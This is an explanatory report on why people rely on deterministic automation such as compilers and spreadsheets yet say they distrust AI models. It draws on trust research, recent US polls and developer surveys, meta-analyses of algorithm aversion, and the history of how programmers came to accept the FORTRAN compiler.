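# Why people accept deterministic automation but resist AI: understandability, predictability and trust

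## What do trust, determinism and understandability mean here?

Automation is technology that takes over part of a person's work by selecting data, transforming information, making decisions or controlling a process. Examples include autopilots, paper-mill controllers and office software. People who use automation seldom know in detail how it works. Programmers run compilers, which translate their code for the machine, without reading the compiler's own code. Accountants act on spreadsheets that somebody else built, and managers hand tasks to colleagues whose thinking they cannot see. Yet many people say they do not trust AI models with comparable work. How real that difference is depends a good deal on what one means by "trust", and by "deterministic", "predictable", "understandable" and "correct", which people use almost interchangeably about machines.

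Unless the text names another kind, "AI model" here means a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) or an agent built on one, which can also take actions such as opening files and running programs.

For example, a manager at a firm of forty people might have to work out the monthly payroll. One employee has worked 160 hours at £20 an hour and six hours of overtime at time and a half, so her gross pay is £3,200 plus £180, or £3,380. Her pension contribution is 5% of that, £169, and tax comes off afterwards. The manager can do the sums in a spreadsheet, give them to a payroll clerk, or paste the timesheets and pay rules into an AI model and ask for the figures.

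### What the machines do with an input

A compiler translates the program a programmer typed into instructions that a processor can execute. It follows fixed rules and stops with an error message if the text breaks the grammar of the programming language. A manager wouldn't use a compiler to process timesheets, but a compiler produced the spreadsheet program on the manager's computer.

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each holding either a typed value or a formula that refers to other cells. When a value changes, the program recalculates every formula that depends on it. For example, if the overtime cell changes from six to eight, gross pay becomes £3,440 and the pension deduction becomes £172.

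A large language model splits the text it receives into short pieces called tokens. It computes how probable each possible next token is, using billions of numbers set during training on a large body of text. The software around the model picks one token, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

### Trust and reliance

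*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust in this sense does not apply where the outcome is certain or nobody stands to lose anything.

Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. Lee and See connect trust, which is an attitude, to reliance through a series of steps taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the agent shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to switch it on, but still run the process by hand because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust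 to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they think little of. A survey of whether people trust AI therefore measures something different from a log of how often they use it.

Researchers who study organisations often use the word "trust" differently. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This makes trust an intention, which comes one step after an attitude in the chain. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) reconciles the two definitions with the example of a car's navigation system. A driver says she trusts it to find the best route at rush hour, then stays on her usual road. On this account,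 she need not be contradicting herself, because she has weighed what she expects from following the system against what she expects from ignoring it. Confidence in her own reading of the traffic may have decided the matter. *Trust Us* uses "trust" for the intention. This report follows Lee and See in using it for the attitude, which makes it possible to ask why someone with a good opinion of a system declines to use it.

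Philosophers tend to define trust more strictly than either group. Most of them think it is reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, but they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier thought it was goodwill. She held that people we trust can betray us, whereas an alarm clock that breaks can only disappoint us. By that test, the manager can trust the clerk but can only rely on the spreadsheet. A comparison of clerks with spreadsheets needs the looser definition, because Baier's rules out trusting a spreadsheet from the start. But people also use the stricter sense in ordinary speech, and some who say they don't trust an AI model may well mean something close to what Baier meant.

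### When trust fits the system

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. To describe the behaviour that may result, they use two terms that Parasuraman and Riley introduced in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse. In one case of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

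Besides whether the overall level of trust is right, Lee and See also ask how finely trust tracks differences in capability, which they call resolution. If a manager trusts a careless colleague's payroll sheet almost as much as a careful colleague's, her trust has poor resolution. They use specificity to mean how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The manager might sensibly trust her sheet to multiply hours by rates but distrust its tax column in the first month after the tax rates change.

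Overreliance means accepting output that one should have checked or rejected. Raees and Papangelis, who review experiments on AI advice, define it more narrowly as accepting incorrect advice, and define underreliance as rejecting correct advice. This works in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answers. But under the narrow definition, a manager who approves forty payslips without reading them has not over-relied if all forty happen to be right. Under the broader definition she has, if her job required her to check them. Raees and Papangelis themselves note that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will perform well but is merely complying with it.

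Algorithm aversion is a form of disuse in which people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs better. A manager who gives the payroll to a clerk because the clerk makes fewer mistakes than an algorithm would is not averse to algorithms, because her trust is well calibrated.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information a person needs to calibrate trust into three bases, which they call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far, its reliability and its ability to get the job done. Process is how it works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. Purpose is why somebody built it and whether its present use is one the designers intended. For the payroll sheet, performance is last year's payslips and how many needed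 correcting, and process is the formulas. Purpose is harder to see from the sheet itself. Perhaps a former colleague built it for salaried staff, and someone has since added hourly workers.

Lee and See drew these bases partly from research on trust between people. They match each basis to one of the three factors by which, according to Mayer and colleagues, one person judges whether another is trustworthy. Performance corresponds to ability, the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. Someone may be able in one domain but not in another, so a firm may trust an analyst with technical work but not with an important customer. Process corresponds to integrity, the truster's perception that the other person adheres to principles the truster finds acceptable. Purpose corresponds to benevolence, the extent to which the other person wants to do the truster good, apart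 from any profit motive. Mayer and colleagues treat the three factors as separable. For example, a mentor who means well but does not know how the company works can damage a career.

Some of these pairs match more closely than others. Ability and performance are nearly the same thing. Integrity in a payroll clerk means, among other things, applying the same overtime rule to everyone, including the director's nephew. The nearest equivalent in a spreadsheet is a formula that runs unchanged down the column, which is consistent but has no principle behind it. Benevolence has no counterpart inside the machine. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but they argue that it embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may read motives into a machine anyway once it takes on human characteristics such as speech.

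People also use one basis of trust to draw conclusions about another. A year of correct payslips suggests to the manager that the formulas are sound, and looking at the formulas gives her some idea of how the system will perform next month. If what she then observes contradicts such an inference, Lee and See expect her trust to fall.

### Four properties that do not imply one another

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input and the same system state. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines deterministic algorithms in almost the same way but leaves out the state, which can affect the output. A payroll sheet that keeps a running total for the tax year may deduct different amounts from the same monthly salary in May and November, but it is still deterministic because the stored total has changed. The Dictionary of Algorithms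 and Data Structures' *deterministic algorithm* entry covers such cases by counting everything since the algorithm started from its initial state as "the input".

That entry also defines a deterministic algorithm as one whose behaviour somebody can completely predict from the input. The everyday sense of "predict" is misleading here. Some solitaire programs, for example, number their deals. Deal 4,017 always puts the same cards in the same places, because the program derives the shuffle from the number by fixed arithmetic. But a player who has never seen deal 4,017 can't know where the ace of spades will be without doing that arithmetic, which amounts to running the program.

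Predictability, in the sense that matters to a user, depends partly on the user. Actual predictability is how often the user forecasts the output correctly, and felt predictability is how well the user believes they can forecast it. A manager who has run a payroll spreadsheet only in quiet months may feel sure she can predict its results and be wrong the first time somebody goes on parental leave. Predictability is also different from trust, although many authors have equated them. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His staff can predict his reaction, which makes them less likely to bring him bad news. Lee and See count predictability as part of performance, but their own table of earlier studies lists one author's "predictability" under process, so even specialists do not fully agree on how to classify it.

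Understandability is how well a person can follow why a system produces its output. Most people who own a microwave oven can predict what two minutes will do to a bowl of soup, but few could explain how the oven heats it. The oven is predictable but not understandable to them, though a physicist would find it both.

A system can be easy to understand and still be wrong. If nobody changes the kitchen clock when the clocks go forward in spring, the whole household knows why it is an hour slow. Judging whether an output is correct requires a specification, which states what output counts as correct for each input. For the clock, the specification is the legal time. For the payroll, it is the contracts, timesheets and tax rules, which together make £180 the right overtime pay for six hours, whether a person or a machine does the sum. Much office work has no specification. For example, no document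 lays down the one correct wording of a condolence letter to a client.

Correctness does not require determinism either. A taxi driver may take different streets on different nights and reach the right address every time.

### What the manager can inspect

The manager can see the most in the spreadsheet. Every input is on the screen. She can click on a cell and read its formula, change a number and watch the result, or work out one payslip by hand and compare. But forty rows and a dozen columns make 480 cells to click on, and a figure typed over a formula looks like its neighbours until she clicks on it. She also has to compare the formulas with the specification to check whether their author understood the pay rules. With most commercial products, she cannot read the code of the spreadsheet program itself, because the vendor ships only the compiled version.

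With the clerk, she can still check the timesheets and payslips. She can also look at his notes, watch him work and ask how he arrived at a figure. She can't observe his thinking, though, and his explanation is his own report of it. He is not deterministic, and on a bad day he may type a 6 as a 9. Her trust may also rest partly on his professional qualification and his contract.

With the AI model, she can read the request, the rules she pasted in and the reply, and she can send the same request again and compare the answers. If she asks for an explanation of its working, the model will give one, but it generates the explanation token by token, as it did the figures, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation that produced them. Makers of commercial models mostly keep the underlying numbers private. Some developers publish theirs, but if she downloaded a copy she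 would have billions of numbers and no cell containing the overtime rule. The provider may also replace the model with a newer version from one month to the next, so that the same request goes to a different system.

She could instead ask the AI model to write the spreadsheet, then use the spreadsheet to produce the payslips. She could read and test the formulas without knowing how the model came up with them, just as she does not need to know what the clerk was thinking when he built last year's spreadsheet.

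## Do people really resist AI more than other automation?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they have little trust in AI, but more of them use it every year. People can rely on a technology without trusting it much. Neither their distrust nor their growing use shows that people resist AI more than other automation. To test that, pollsters would have to ask the same people about both AI and other automation, such as payroll software, and they rarely do.

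### Use has risen while stated trust has hardly moved

More US adults had used AI tools in 2026 than in 2025, but their trust in AI-generated information barely changed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March, found that 51% had used AI tools to research something they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who had used AI to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share who said they had never used an AI tool fell from 33% to 27%. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", compared with 22% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University, 2025). Another 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% chose "hardly ever".

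Using AI while trusting it only some of the time may be consistent, though Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls it a striking contradiction. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right some of the time can still ask it which shrubs grow in shade, because a wrong answer does little harm and the garden centre can correct it. "Only some of the time" may even be an accurate answer, since AI models make mistakes and the poll question doesn't name a task. An accountant asked how often she can trust information from spreadsheets would similarly want to know who made them.

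Other pollsters find much the same with different questions. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and that 58% trusted it little or not at all. AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by the Associated Press and the institute NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August. It found that 11% used chatbots daily, up from 6% in 2024, and that 49% were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots or AI search results is reliable and factual. On this measure, trust has risen slightly since 2024, along with use.

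How many people use AI is uncertain. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 24% used chatbots daily. That is more than twice AP-NORC's figure, and Pew ran its survey five months earlier. Pew also found that 49% of adults use chatbots at all, compared with 33% in 2024, though it changed the wording in between. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Some people also rely on AI without really choosing to. In the Pew survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

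Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, around the time ChatGPT became widely known. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since, as AI use has grown. The June 2026 figure comes from a survey of 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

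Views on whether AI does harm have been less steady. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, up from 44% the year before.

Low trust in AI should also be compared with trust in other sources of information. In AP-NORC's survey, only 44% of adults trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount, and 18% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what the federal government publishes about inflation. The wording differs from the chatbot question, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But a public that doubts the government's inflation figures was unlikely to place much trust in a new kind of software.

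Trust in AI also varies by country. In the 2025 Trust Barometer, an international survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. Some of that gap may come from differences in how readily people give approving answers to surveys. But language models work the same way in both countries, so their unpredictability or opacity can't explain the rest.

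### Developers use compilers and AI models side by side

Software developers should be a better test than the general public, because they run compilers all day and many now use AI models alongside them. The longest series of surveys comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, and the share with a positive view of AI tools fell from over 70% to 60%.

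People who use AI more often are more likely to trust it. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in the 2025 results, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Perhaps experience builds trust, or people who already trust AI use it more often. A single survey can't show which. Either way, about half of daily users did not say they trusted it.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (October 2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Only 17.2% of developers use no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. Nearly half said they trust AI when they can verify its work, and just 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). When judging code or a technical answer from AI, 78.7% consider it important or very important that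 it names its sources. These answers don't continue the earlier series, which fell from 43% to 33%, because that series measured trust in AI's accuracy in general and the new questions ask about trust under stated conditions. The new answers suggest that many developers who looked distrustful in earlier years may have meant that they wanted to check AI's work.

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors to the site are more likely to answer. The question on use also changed in 2026, from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents "in your role at work", which complicates comparisons with 2025.

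Companies that sell tools to developers report even heavier use. JetBrains, which makes programming software, found that 90% of the professional developers it surveyed between May and July 2026 use AI coding agents at least weekly, according to Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work* (2026). ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports that Sonar, which sells code-review software, found that 72% of developers use AI tools every day, although 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Fewer than half review the code before committing it. Sonar has a commercial interest in that distrust, and the word "fully" makes it easy to answer no. Few careful programmers fully trust their colleagues' code either, which is why teams reviewed one another's work long before AI could write any.

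A more telling figure in Sonar's survey is that 38% of respondents say AI-generated code takes more effort to review than code written by their human colleagues. But this compares AI with people rather than with other automation, and surveys don't usually measure how much developers trust their compilers. Most developers never read the instructions a compiler produces, so they clearly rely on it heavily, and their extra checking of AI-written code is a real difference in behaviour. That difference doesn't show whether AI meets more resistance than compilers did when they were equally new, since some programmers in the 1950s resisted compilers too.

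### What experiments measure

Experiments can control the comparison in a way that polls usually don't. In a typical study, half the participants read that a recommendation came from a human adviser, and the other half read that the same recommendation came from an AI. Everyone then rates it or decides whether to follow it. Two large meta-analyses published in 2025 pool the results of many such studies.

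Zehnle and colleagues (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes and found that people respond a little less favourably to AI than to a human. The average was Cohen's *d* of −0.21, where

*d* = (average rating of AI − average rating of human) ÷ standard deviation

and the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average.

Suppose two groups rate the same investment advice from 1 to 7, one believing it came from a human and the other believing it came from an AI. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a *d* of −0.21 means the AI group's average rating is about 0.3 points lower, perhaps 4.5 instead of 4.8. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the human-adviser group gives a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Most of the variation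 in ratings therefore comes from something other than who people think gave the advice.

An effect this small can still matter to a business. If people follow advice only when they would rate it 5 or higher, about 45 in 100 follow the human in this example and about 37 in 100 follow the AI. For a bank advising a million customers, that is a difference of about 80,000 people. But it is far from the general refusal that the word "resistance" suggests.

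The average also covers very different situations. Zehnle and colleagues found that the response to AI varied with the domain, the year, the design of the study and the term it used for the machine. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested a possible explanation for some of this variation on 163 studies. They argue that people prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable at the task and don't think the task calls for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human. Detecting fraud among millions of card payments meets both conditions. Psychotherapy doesn't meet the second, because patients want attention to what is particular about them, however capable the machine is.

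Public opinion about particular tasks fits this fairly well. Gallup asked whether AI performs various tasks better or worse than people. The share answering "worse" fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. It barely changed for hiring recommendations, where applicants may well want someone to consider them as individuals. Most people who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as a person, and few think it is better.

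The same two conditions also help explain why people accept compilers and spreadsheets, though Qin and colleagues weren't writing about them. People don't think a clerk multiplies hours by rates more reliably than a spreadsheet, and they don't want their overtime calculation personalized. Compilers and accounting software do almost only this kind of work. People give some of it to AI models too, but they also ask them for medical advice, condolence letters and opinions on job applicants. People may therefore respond differently to the two kinds of machine partly because they use them for different tasks.

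These meta-analyses can't show whether people resist AI more than other automation, because nearly all the studies in them compare AI with a human, not with deterministic software. A *d* of −0.21 is equally consistent with people disliking AI in particular and with people disliking any machine that takes over from a person, in which case a payroll program in the same experiment would have done just as badly. "AI" in this literature also includes robots and simple algorithms, many of them deterministic, as well as language models. The studies that first described algorithm aversion, for instance, predate chatbots by years.

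### Does the name make a difference?

A few experiments come closer to comparing AI with ordinary software by changing what the researchers call the system. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer et al., 2022) reports two such experiments, with 397 and 622 participants. The researchers described automated decision-making systems to lay people, varying only whether they used "computer program", "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or another term. The term affected how participants perceived the system, including how complex they thought it was, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

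Since only the wording changed, part of people's reaction to AI must be a reaction to the name. A software company could in principle change how much customers trust a product just by renaming it. The name's effect also makes opinion polls harder to interpret, since nearly all of them ask about "AI". Studies are harder to compare too, because a researcher who tests an "algorithm" and another who tests an "AI" may get different results from the same system.

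Pollsters' descriptions of AI may skew the answers they get. Quinnipiac introduced AI to its respondents as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", which probably leads people to compare AI with a person. Payroll software also fits that description, since clerks used to do the sums by hand, but few people would think to mention it when a pollster asks how they feel about AI.

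Langer and colleagues could not find out how people respond to the systems themselves, because their participants only read descriptions. None of them watched a spreadsheet return the same figure every time or an AI model word an answer differently on a second attempt. A direct test would give people the same task, such as forty payslips, with help from either a deterministic program or an AI model. Both systems would make the same number of mistakes, of the same size, and the experimenter would record how much people said they trusted the system and how often they checked its output. Testing each system under both names would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues' more recent finding about labels cannot replace this test, because studies that use different labels usually also differ in their tasks and participants.

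### Objections that have nothing to do with how AI works

A payroll clerk may object to AI because she expects it to do payroll well, and making the model more predictable would only strengthen her objection. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of adults thought advances in AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Gallup found that 79% expect fewer US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73%. As usual, people worry less about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% in 2025. TechRadar reports that 17% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey worry about being replaced.

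Some evidence suggests that fear of losing a job affects how people judge AI, not just how they feel about the economy. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to AI in countries with low unemployment, where the technology is the same but losing a job to it is less frightening.

Many people also distrust the companies that make and use AI. Only 27% of Americans told Gallup that they trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, and 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure. In Lee and See's terms, this is distrust of purpose, and it can be reasonable even when the output is correct. For example, a free budgeting app may add up someone's spending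 correctly and sell the results to advertisers.

Some opposition to AI doesn't concern its output. Quinnipiac found that Americans oppose having an AI data centre built in their community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as part of the reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. People might give similar reasons for opposing an aluminium smelter. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 49% of people viewed companies' use of AI to make advertisements negatively and 19% positively. An advertisement doesn't have to meet a specification, so these critics can't mainly be objecting to errors.

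People can close a chatbot they dislike, but an employee can't opt out of an AI system that sets her shifts. In a Quinnipiac poll, four in five Americans said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. The Rutgers survey also found that people were far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them than with AI they use themselves. People may well object to taking orders from any machine. Quinnipiac did not ask about a supervisor that ran on fixed rules, and it isn't obvious that people would like one better.

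People who want a human involved can seem to be rejecting AI when they aren't. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, and Brian O'Neill, another Quinnipiac computer scientist, takes the result as a sign of distrust. But only 14% would rely on a human alone, while 81% wanted both, so 84% would have AI take part. Wanting both is also sensible if they tend to make different mistakes, because the less accurate reader may catch something the other misses.

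Quinnipiac's breakdown by self-reported knowledge is the best evidence in these polls that worrying about AI in general and distrusting its output are separate attitudes. Among people who say they know a great deal about AI, 50% are very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who say they know hardly anything. But the first group is also more likely to trust AI's information most or almost all of the time (25% against 12%). These groups are about a seventh and a fifth of the sample, so the percentages are rough. Similarly, members of Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, are far more likely than the oldest Americans to trust what AI tells them (26% against 6%), but also more likely to expect it to destroy jobs (81% against 57%).

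Some complaints do concern how AI works. When Stack Overflow asked developers what keeps them from using AI to learn, 38% cited a lack of trust in the results. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. This is a clear difference from compilers, which reject a line they cannot parse, whereas an AI model may return plausible code with errors that the developer has to find.

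## How did programmers come to trust compilers?

Programmers distrusted compilers at first. In the early 1950s nearly all of them wrote in machine code, the numbers a processor executes directly, or in assembly language, which gives those numbers short names. Several groups had built "automatic programming" systems to take over some of this work, but experienced programmers thought little of them. The fullest record of what changed their minds is *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) by John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the compiler for FORTRAN, a language for scientific calculation. His account isn't neutral, but he concedes that the sceptics had often been right about earlier systems.

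### Why experts doubted automatic programming

The early systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Most of them simulated a computer that was easier to program, with floating-point arithmetic (calculation with very large, very small and fractional numbers) that the machines of the time had no circuits for. A calculation that took an hour in hand-written code might take all day, on a machine that was expensive to run.

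The promoters of these systems made matters worse by claiming that they had an almost human ability to understand what users wanted. Anyone who looked closely found clumsy programs that did clerical chores and were full of exceptions. When Backus and two colleagues gave talks about FORTRAN to IBM customers in 1954 and 1955, their listeners had heard such claims before and offered almost no suggestions. The team's own forecasts were not much more reliable. In its 1954 report, the team said that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and for over two years it kept expecting to finish the compiler in about six months.

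Professional pride also contributed to programmers' resistance. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus describes a "priesthood" of programmers who welcomed simple tools that eased their own drudgery but scorned any plan to let ordinary people write programs. His main example is the neglect of an algebraic compiler that Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954. But other programmers had practical reasons to ignore that compiler, since it slowed programs about tenfold and ran on Whirlwind, the only machine of its kind.

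Some people doubted that a compiler was possible. In 1951 and 1952, Grace Hopper wrote one called A-0, which assembled programs from ready-made subroutines. Hopper (1978), in *Keynote Address*, recalls colleagues telling her that a computer could only do arithmetic and lacked the imagination and dexterity to write a program. She documented A-0 with flow charts and a line-by-line description in English because she was sure nobody would believe it worked. She took 200 copies of her paper to a conference in Pittsburgh and brought about 100 home.

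### Why FORTRAN had to be fast

The FORTRAN team believed that customers might well reject the compiler if its code ran only half as fast as hand-written code. The inefficiency of earlier automatic coding systems had been hard to notice because arithmetic was so slow. Suppose a program on an older machine spent 90 minutes on floating-point arithmetic and 10 minutes on housekeeping, such as counting repetitions and finding numbers in memory. If automatic coding doubled the housekeeping, the job took 110 minutes instead of 100, and few people would mind. But FORTRAN was for the IBM 704, which had circuits that did floating-point arithmetic about ten times faster. The same job would take 9 minutes of arithmetic and 10 of housekeeping, so doubling the housekeeping would make the job more than 50% longer.

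The case for a compiler rested on the cost of programming. In 1954 a computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up between a quarter and half of the computer's time. Backus therefore put programming and debugging at up to three-quarters of the cost of running a centre. For example, a centre that spent $50,000 on programmers and $50,000 on the computer, and used half its machine time for debugging, would spend $75,000 of its $100,000 on programming and debugging.

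On those figures, even a slow compiler would have saved money on average. Backus (1958) reports in *Automatic Programming* that FORTRAN cut the cost of programming and debugging by about four to one, which would reduce the $75,000 in the example to about $19,000. If the finished programs ran at half speed, the $25,000 of machine time would double to $50,000, but the total would still fall from $100,000 to about $69,000. But the team had reason to worry about its most important customers, the aerospace companies that bought most 704s, because they had very large calculations to run. For a job that cost $10,000 to program and $90,000 to run, the same compiler would have raised the total from $100,000 to about $182,500.

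The team therefore put most of its effort into efficiency. The compiler simulated the flow of each program to estimate which parts would run most often, then used the estimates to allocate the 704's three index registers, the circuits that keep track of positions in a list. This made compiling slow. *FORTRAN* (Backus and Heising, 1964) reports that the compiler took about a minute to translate a program containing only the word STOP. One of the first large programs took 20 minutes to compile, ten of them on an analysis that changed nothing.

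### How quickly FORTRAN spread

IBM sent the compiler to its 704 customers in April 1957. General Motors' research laboratories were among the early users. George Ryckman reports in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that FORTRAN made up 40% of the computing load on their 704 by the end of the year. Programming and coding took a fifth to a tenth of the effort they had taken in assembly language. The total cost of a typical programming job, including machine time, fell by a factor of two and a half.

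Backus cites a survey of 26 installations in April 1958, in which more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems and almost all used it for some. In his 1958 paper, he writes that by that autumn some 60 installations, with about 66 computers, "are thought" to have been using FORTRAN to produce more than half their machine instructions. These figures come from IBM. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, overstates the later one by writing that FORTRAN generated over half of all code run on IBM computers, when the figure covers only the 704.

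At a 1978 conference on the history of programming languages, a former sceptic asked Backus why a hostile audience had accepted FORTRAN so quickly. Backus answered that there were many reasons, but "mainly it was economics" (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

### Was correctness in doubt too?

Most of the recorded doubts about compilers concern efficiency. *The Start of the ALGOL Effort*, a history of another early programming language, also calls efficiency the biggest problem of automatic coding. The blog post *only for sissies* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's list of objections to FORTRAN. Programmers said nobody could build it, it would waste machine time if somebody did, and no respectable programmer would use it anyway. They don't seem to have argued that it would give wrong answers.

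This list may be incomplete. Backus and Hopper were recalling, some twenty years later, objections they had largely overcome, and Backus warns that a participant's memory is unreliable. For years he said that a demonstration at MIT had given him the idea of using algebraic notation, until he saw a copy of his own 1954 letter showing that his team had the idea before the demonstration.

People did question the compiler's correctness once they could read the compiled code. Backus (1978) says in *Transcript of Presentation* that the compiler sometimes rearranged a program so radically that his own team thought it had made an error, until they studied the code and concluded that it was right. At General Motors, Ryckman and his colleagues read the output for fun, either marvelling at the compiler or doubting that its output made sense. They also found many real translation errors. After the release,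 Backus's team spent months fixing bugs that customers reported by telegram, letter and telephone.

Early compilers made mistakes, but so did people who coded by hand. Hopper remembers programmers who miscopied subroutines, turning a 4 into a space symbol or a B into a 13. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) wrote in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* that FORTRAN was meant to produce programs as good as those of human coders "but without the errors". At centres where debugging already took up to half the machine time, an occasional compiler mistake did not greatly surprise programmers.

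Backus and Heising write that the computing community also inspected the compiled programs, found them acceptable and slowly made more use of the system. IBM sent every installation a complete listing of the compiler, in a volume four or five inches thick. A longer version of Hamming's passage, in the mailing-list message *What were the complaints of binary code programmers that not accept Assembly?*, describes programmers poring over maps of where an assembler had stored everything, although they no longer needed the information.

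### Why programmers no longer read the output

A modern programmer usually has a published standard that defines each statement in the language. FORTRAN's first users had only IBM's 51-page manual. Committees later wrote formal standards, including FORTRAN 77, which the American standards body ANSI approved in April 1978, according to *FORTRAN Empire 1957–1990*. Like the payroll rules, a standard is a specification, so people who disagree about a compiled program can use it to settle whether the compiler or the programmer made the mistake. It can't settle every dispute, because the standard for C, a language that operating systems depend on, leaves some cases undefined. If a C program adds 1 to the largest value a signed integer can hold, the compiler may do anything.

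The standard matters because a compiler has to preserve only the meaning of the source program (the text the programmer wrote). For example, Backus and colleagues show a FORTRAN formula for the root of a quadratic equation in which the term B/2.0 appears twice. The compiled program computes the root the programmer asked for, but it calculates B/2.0 only once and squares it by ordinary multiplication, which is faster than the general routine for powers.

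Calling compilers predictable is misleading without saying what the user is predicting. The FORTRAN compiler could turn the same looping statement into no instructions in one program and many scattered ones in another, and the results sometimes surprised even the people who built it. Few programmers today could predict the instructions their compiler will produce either. But what they need to predict is what the program will do when it runs, and they can do that as far as they understand their own source code.

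Test suites, which are large sets of small programs with known results, check whether a compiler follows the standard. If a program should print 42 but prints 41, the developers know something is wrong before they release the new version. Hopper later supervised a set of validation programs for COBOL, a business language, while in the US Navy. Such tests let buyers compare compilers from different manufacturers without reading their code. But they can only find errors in the cases somebody thought to include.

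Other users find many of a compiler's remaining errors. In 1957, Hal Stern collected bug reports from FORTRAN customers, passed them to the people responsible and sent correction cards to every installation. Popular compilers now have millions of users. Suppose a bug affects one compilation in a million. A programmer who compiles 50 times a day would encounter it about once in 55 years. But if all users combined compile a million times a day, someone will encounter it about once a day on average, and once the developers fix it, the correction is available to everyone. When a program goes wrong, the programmer is therefore usually right to suspect her own code first.

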